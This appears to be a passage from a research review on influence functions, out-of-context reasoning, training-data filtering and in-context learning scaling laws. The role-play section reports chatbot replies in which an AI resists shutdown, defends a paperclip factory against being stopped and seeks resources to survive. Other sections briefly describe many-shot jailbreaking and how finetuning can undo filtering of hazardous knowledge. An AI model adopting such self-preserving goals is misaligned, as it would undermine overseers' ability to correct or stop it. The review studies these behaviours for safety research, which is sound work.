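### Whether influence scores find the right texts

The agreement on word order is reassuring, but it checks only one finding. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performs poorly in most settings. They finetuned two chat models with 7 billion weights on small datasets whose examples belonged to known categories, then checked whether the top-scoring example came from the same category as the test case. One dataset mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones. For harmful replies from Llama 2, three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 8% expected from picking at random. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded in 97.7% of cases.

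This is a bad result, but the setting has little in common with the 2023 study:

| | Grosse and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Pretraining | Finetuning |
| Weights considered | MLP layers | Small matrices added to the attention layers |
| Curvature | EK-FAC | DataInf, LiSSA with 10 steps, or none |
| Standard of accuracy | Agreement with the PBRF | Same category as the test case |

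Ten steps is very few for LiSSA, which often needs thousands to be accurate. Category is also an imperfect standard, because the example that most affects a reply may belong to a different one. But it is a reasonable standard for the harmful data, because Llama 2 stayed almost as safe as before when finetuned on harmless examples alone, and gave harmful replies to about 90% of harmful requests when finetuned on the mixed data. So the critique holds for these methods when they are applied to finetuning. Grosse and colleagues had warned that finetuning would be harder to analyze, since the final weights then depend heavily on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining.

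Li and colleagues' explanations carry over less well. They argue that damping outweighs the curvature matrix in large models, so that influence scores reduce to plain comparisons of gradients. This requires the curvature to be small relative to λ in the directions that matter, which their condition that the matrix has low rank doesn't guarantee. In the pretrained models, removing the curvature matrix left the top texts with no noticeable relationship to the query. Li and colleagues also point out that harmful and harmless finetuning moved the weights equally far, with very different effects on behavior. But the influence formula multiplies the change in weights by the query gradient, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

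In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining more directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus and again on the same corpus without sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they checked whether the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed material. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% did. The figure was 35% at best for facts and only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%.

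Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences in one model mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These sentences may matter, since removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three or four percentage points. But the test used only facts that the model missed after the removal, which weakens this explanation. These models were also much smaller than Anthropic's. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study that used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, where texts supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. A high-ranking text is therefore a good lead on what shaped an output, but it needs checking before anyone treats it as the source.

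Newer methods improve on parts of this approach. TrackStar, which estimates curvature differently, did best on facts in the 2026 test, while K-FAC, the version without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent overall. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC and refines the result iteratively, which Hong and colleagues describe as more accurate. MAGIC and SOURCE follow the steps of training and could match retraining more closely, but they are hard to apply to many queries. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture. Checking any of these methods against retraining is slow, and random variation between training runs makes the comparison less precise. The retraining for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

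### Imitation or planning in role-play

The most contested use of the scores is on replies in which the early chatbot played a misaligned AI. One is the shutdown exchange. In another, a user asks the chatbot to think like a superintelligent agent and plan how to make many paperclips, and its plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In a third, the chatbot says its goals are to become superintelligent and to acquire resources in order to survive.

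In the 52-billion-parameter model, the texts that most influenced the paperclip plan and the stated goals were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. None contained sentences nearly identical to the replies. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model was imitating, at an abstract level, what it had learned from its training text about how such AI agents behave. They found no influential texts about complex planning, though they might have expected some if the replies had come from planning.

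They rightly called this only weak evidence against planning, because a general ability to plan could come from a very large number of texts, none of which would rank near the top. They preferred imitation because it is the simpler explanation.

The scores may also reflect the topic of a reply instead of the trait of interest. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Concept Influence* (2026) showed that standard influence scores tend to find texts that share generic concepts with a query, and that measuring influence on a chosen concept works better. An article about dangerous AI might rank highly just because the reply is about AI. The desert story is evidence against this in the shutdown case, since it has no AI in it and shares only the struggle to survive with the reply.

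A harder problem is that a model could be both imitating and planning. One of the top texts for the stated goals explains that a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off. A model could learn to repeat this conclusion, or it could learn the reasoning and apply it to other goals, and the passage would get a high score either way. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a model without such passages and test whether it still produced self-preserving plans for unfamiliar goals.

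## Learning from scattered training documents and from examples in a prompt

Deleting passages from the training data, as that test would require, doesn't always remove the information in them, because other texts may imply it. Influence scores might not reveal this evidence either if it is spread thinly over thousands of texts. *Connecting the Dots* examines whether a language model can put such evidence together by itself.

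### A definition and a city without a name

*Inductive out-of-context reasoning* means inferring a hidden fact from evidence spread over many training documents, and using it with none of those documents in the prompt. To test for it, researchers generate training documents from the fact by one procedure and test questions by another, so that the questions look nothing like the documents. They finetune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions, which must be ones it can answer well only if it has learned the fact.

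This differs from memorization because no training document states *z*, and from in-context learning because the evidence is not in the prompt when the model is asked the question.

In the main example, Treutlein and colleagues gave meaningless names, such as "City 50337", to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They finetuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new names each time, on 25,225 short documents about all five cities. One document gives the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 km, and another gives the compass direction between City 50337 and Kinshasa. One distance places the city on a circle around Santiago, a second usually narrows the location to two points, and a third picks out one of them. The team used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added random noise of up to 200 km to each distance.

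The ten models' median errors on distant cities that weren't in the training data averaged 283 km. The models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighboring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57%. No training document mentioned food or countries, so the models had to combine the location they had inferred with what they had already learned about it.

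The choice of cities made this easier. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models mistook it for Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish towns. The team therefore used only large, famous cities, which the models were already likely to name. The 56% applies to identifying a well-known place from indirect evidence, and a model would probably do much worse with an obscure one.

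### Four more tasks

The other tasks change what the model has to infer:

| Task | One training document | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's bias | Often knew the direction of the bias, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The function | Wrote correct definitions of most simple functions |
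| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions, out of five | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of four to six named variables is odd or even | Each variable's value, 0 or 1 | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

A model asked what a function does might sometimes answer "x + 14" whatever its training, and so be right without having learned the function. For most questions, the team therefore used a shuffled baseline, which measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked about the other functions. A model that had learned the 19 function definitions but not which name belonged to which would score 1 in 19 on both the test and the baseline. Finetuned models beat the baselines on all five tasks, though not on every kind of question.

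The coin task is the clearest evidence that the models combined information from many documents, because even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin nine times out of ten. All the models' answers leaned towards 80%, but those of models trained on 80% coins leaned further, and this difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models also overestimated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time in training.

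Parity is easier than it looks because the team drew the variables with replacement, so repeated variables can cancel. For example, A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is odd. Counting the possible draws shows that about 18% of the five-variable sums reduce to a single variable, or roughly 6% of all training documents if the three lengths are equally common. These documents nearly state whether the remaining variable is odd, though a model still has to notice the cancellation.

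Some failures are hard to explain. Models gave the right definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time and of x + 5 almost never, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate experiment with larger constants, they could define x + 883, so unfamiliar numbers didn't cause the failures.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave to both (the functions task was too expensive to include). On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so it seems to have been better at using what it had learned. But OpenAI may have built and finetuned the two models differently, so this is weak evidence about the effect of model size. In a smaller test on parity, the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was better than the 70-billion-weight version at stating the variables' values but worse at using them in some other ways.

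A model can also infer tendencies in its own behavior. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models to follow one tendency, such as always choosing the risky option, and some of the models could then report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as the same inductive ability.

### Running a function backwards

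In the functions task, models that had seen only inputs followed by outputs could name an input that would produce a given output. This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained on a fact in one word order can't produce it in the other.

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the two cases differ in what the model has to store. If a model has learned that a function subtracts 1, it can invert the function with arithmetic it already knows. It can't work out a fictitious president's office from the name in this way. When given a function's definition and a list of candidate names, models could also pick the right name. This looks more like a true reversal, but a model could do it by recalling what each listed name stood for, which is the direction it had learned.

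Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) reported another partial exception in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Finetuned models could reverse some facts when those facts belonged to a larger, consistent body of knowledge. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" with the help of a third statement, that eagles have wings. These exceptions are consistent with the word-order limit because in each one the model has another way to reach the answer.

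### Finetuning against prompting

Treutlein and colleagues compared finetuning GPT-3.5 with prompting it. Prompting did worse on average in every task and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks.

The comparison favored finetuning, which used up to 32,000 documents relevant to a given question, while prompts contained at most 200. The model also had to answer without a scratchpad, and the team didn't try to optimize the prompts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in early trials, and the later GPT-4o did better on cities, though still not as well as a finetuned model. The number of documents probably wasn't the main problem, since going from 10 to 200 barely helped, and 200 flips are enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin 95% of the time. Even so, the finetuned models had probably learned the hidden facts during training, because models that can't work out the answer with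 the documents in the prompt are unlikely to do it by recalling those documents later.

These results are consistent with the 2022 result on longer coin problems, where prompting succeeded because the prompts contained worked steps for the model to imitate. The 2024 prompts contained only raw observations, which the model had to combine without writing anything down. A reasoning model that could write out its calculations would probably identify City 50337 from a few dozen distances.

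Later comparisons suggest that which method works better depends on what the model has to do with the evidence. Lampinen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts through finetuning or in its prompt, with whole training sets in the prompt where possible. Prompting again did far better on reversed facts about fictitious celebrities, and it also did better on syllogisms. But in these tests one or two statements contain the whole answer, whereas no document about City 50337 does. For example, "femp are more dangerous than glon" is all a model needs to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. The team also combined the two methods by having a model draw inferences from the documents in its prompt, then adding these to the finetuning data. In some tests this beat prompting.

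In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial grammars, whose strings have no meaning. Finetuning worked better than prompting for recognizing new strings from the same grammar. The two methods did equally well on different grammars, and both succeeded only when the new grammar was close to the original. The results of prompting depended much more on the model and on the symbols in the grammar. Ghosh and colleagues attribute many of the conflicts between earlier studies to unequal numbers of examples, models of different sizes and finetuning that stopped too early. Their results and the earlier ones give little reason to expect either method to generalize better overall.

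### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The practical worry behind *Connecting the Dots* is that a model could infer a dangerous fact from the rest of its training data even if a developer deleted every statement of that fact. Treutlein and colleagues thought this unlikely for the models of 2024, because those models made such inferences unreliably even from thousands of documents made for the purpose.

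Removing data has since worked well in two large experiments. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without text about certain hazardous areas of biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on questions that made them rate each possible answer separately, and their other abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material.

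Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in and compared removing individual words from the training data with removing whole documents. With medical words removed, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

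Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The GPT-4 results had hinted at the opposite, since they suggested that larger models are better at inferring what was filtered out. But the largest model had 1.8 billion weights, well below even the smaller Llama model that Treutlein and colleagues tested, so the trend could still reverse.

These filters also removed most of the hints because they cut out whole subjects, whereas the city experiment kept thousands of clues and left out only the answer. So the successes support broad filtering but are little evidence about deleting particular facts, where other results are less encouraging. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting particular facts, the answers for only 52 facts went from right to wrong in one of the two corpora. However, the questions were multiple choice, so some answers may have stayed right because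 of good guesses or sentences that the filter missed.

Missed fragments are a simpler problem than inference, and perhaps a more common one. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases quoted in English documents. They also compared two ways of filtering medical words. One leaves the words visible but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. They suggest, citing *Connecting the Dots* among other work, that a model might still learn something from visible words. In the largest models, undoing the placeholder version took about four times as much finetuning as undoing the other.

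A model trained on filtered data may still learn the missing subject easily. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to make such text less likely. At 1 billion weights, this model needed more than 20 times as much finetuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that safe data can support a harmful task even when the model has seen no harmful data. The issue already matters outside language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training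 data.

Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on what it can learn from its prompt.

### How learning from a prompt scales

Researchers often describe in-context learning with a *power law*. Let *n* be the number of examples in the prompt and L the loss on the next answer, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right one. Then

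L(n) = C·n^(−α)

The constant C is the loss after one example, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. On logarithmic axes, changing C moves the line up or down, and changing α changes its slope.

Suppose an archive writes dates in an unusual format, and a prompt contains *n* converted dates followed by a new one to convert. With some invented numbers, the loss would be:

| Examples | C = 2, α = 0.5 | C = 1, α = 0.5 | C = 2, α = 0.25 |
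|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Halving C halves the loss at every number of examples, so the model needs a quarter as many examples to reach a given loss. Halving α does not change the loss at one example, but it raises the loss by a growing factor as examples are added. The model then needs 256 examples instead of 16 to reach a loss of 0.5, and 4,096 instead of 64 to reach 0.25. Further training that changes only C therefore changes the number of examples needed by the same factor for every target loss, while the effect of changing α grows as the target gets lower.

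In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that power laws also hold for behavior that safety training had suppressed, up to hundreds of examples in the prompt.

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different formula by assuming that the model assigns a probability to each possible task and updates it with each example. For example, a model might start with a 1% probability on the archive's format and 99% on the usual one. It would give each correct conversion a probability of 0.9 if it put 100% on the archive's format, and 0.3 if it put 100% on the usual one, because the two formats agree on some dates. Each example then triples the odds in favor of the archive's format. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 81 to 99 after four examples and about 66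 to 1 after eight. The probability of a right answer rises from 31% to 57% and then 89%, and levels off at 90%.

In general, with prior probabilities ρ₊ and ρ₋ for the right and wrong tasks, and P₊ and P₋ for the probabilities that each gives to a correct example, the chance of a right answer is

p(n) = (ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

K measures how much evidence the model takes from each example, and is 1 in the archive case.

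Making a task less likely at the start has a different effect under each law. If the prior is cut from 1% to 0.1%, the Bayesian learner needs about two more examples to reach any given level of performance. In the power law, raising C multiplies the number of examples needed.

Arora and colleagues first compared the formulas on small transformers trained on artificial text. When they fitted whole curves, the error was 2.8% of the average probability with the Bayesian law and 2.7% with the power law, which had a constant added so that its loss could level off above zero. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did better, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2%. On seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the whole-curve errors were about 16% and 17%, and most differences between the laws weren't statistically significant.

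The Bayesian law's main advantage is that its parameters can be interpreted. The artificial text came equally from five sources, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. Finetuning these small models on one source soon shifted the prior towards it, though larger models needed more finetuning. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed the fitted probabilities within every task, including the preferred one. All the laws fitted less well after this training.

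Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. In their fits, unsafe behavior had a lower prior after training, but enough examples could still make it likely. They interpreted this as evidence that the training had changed the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them. That interpretation depends on the Bayesian law being correct. Formulas without a prior fit real models about equally well, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.
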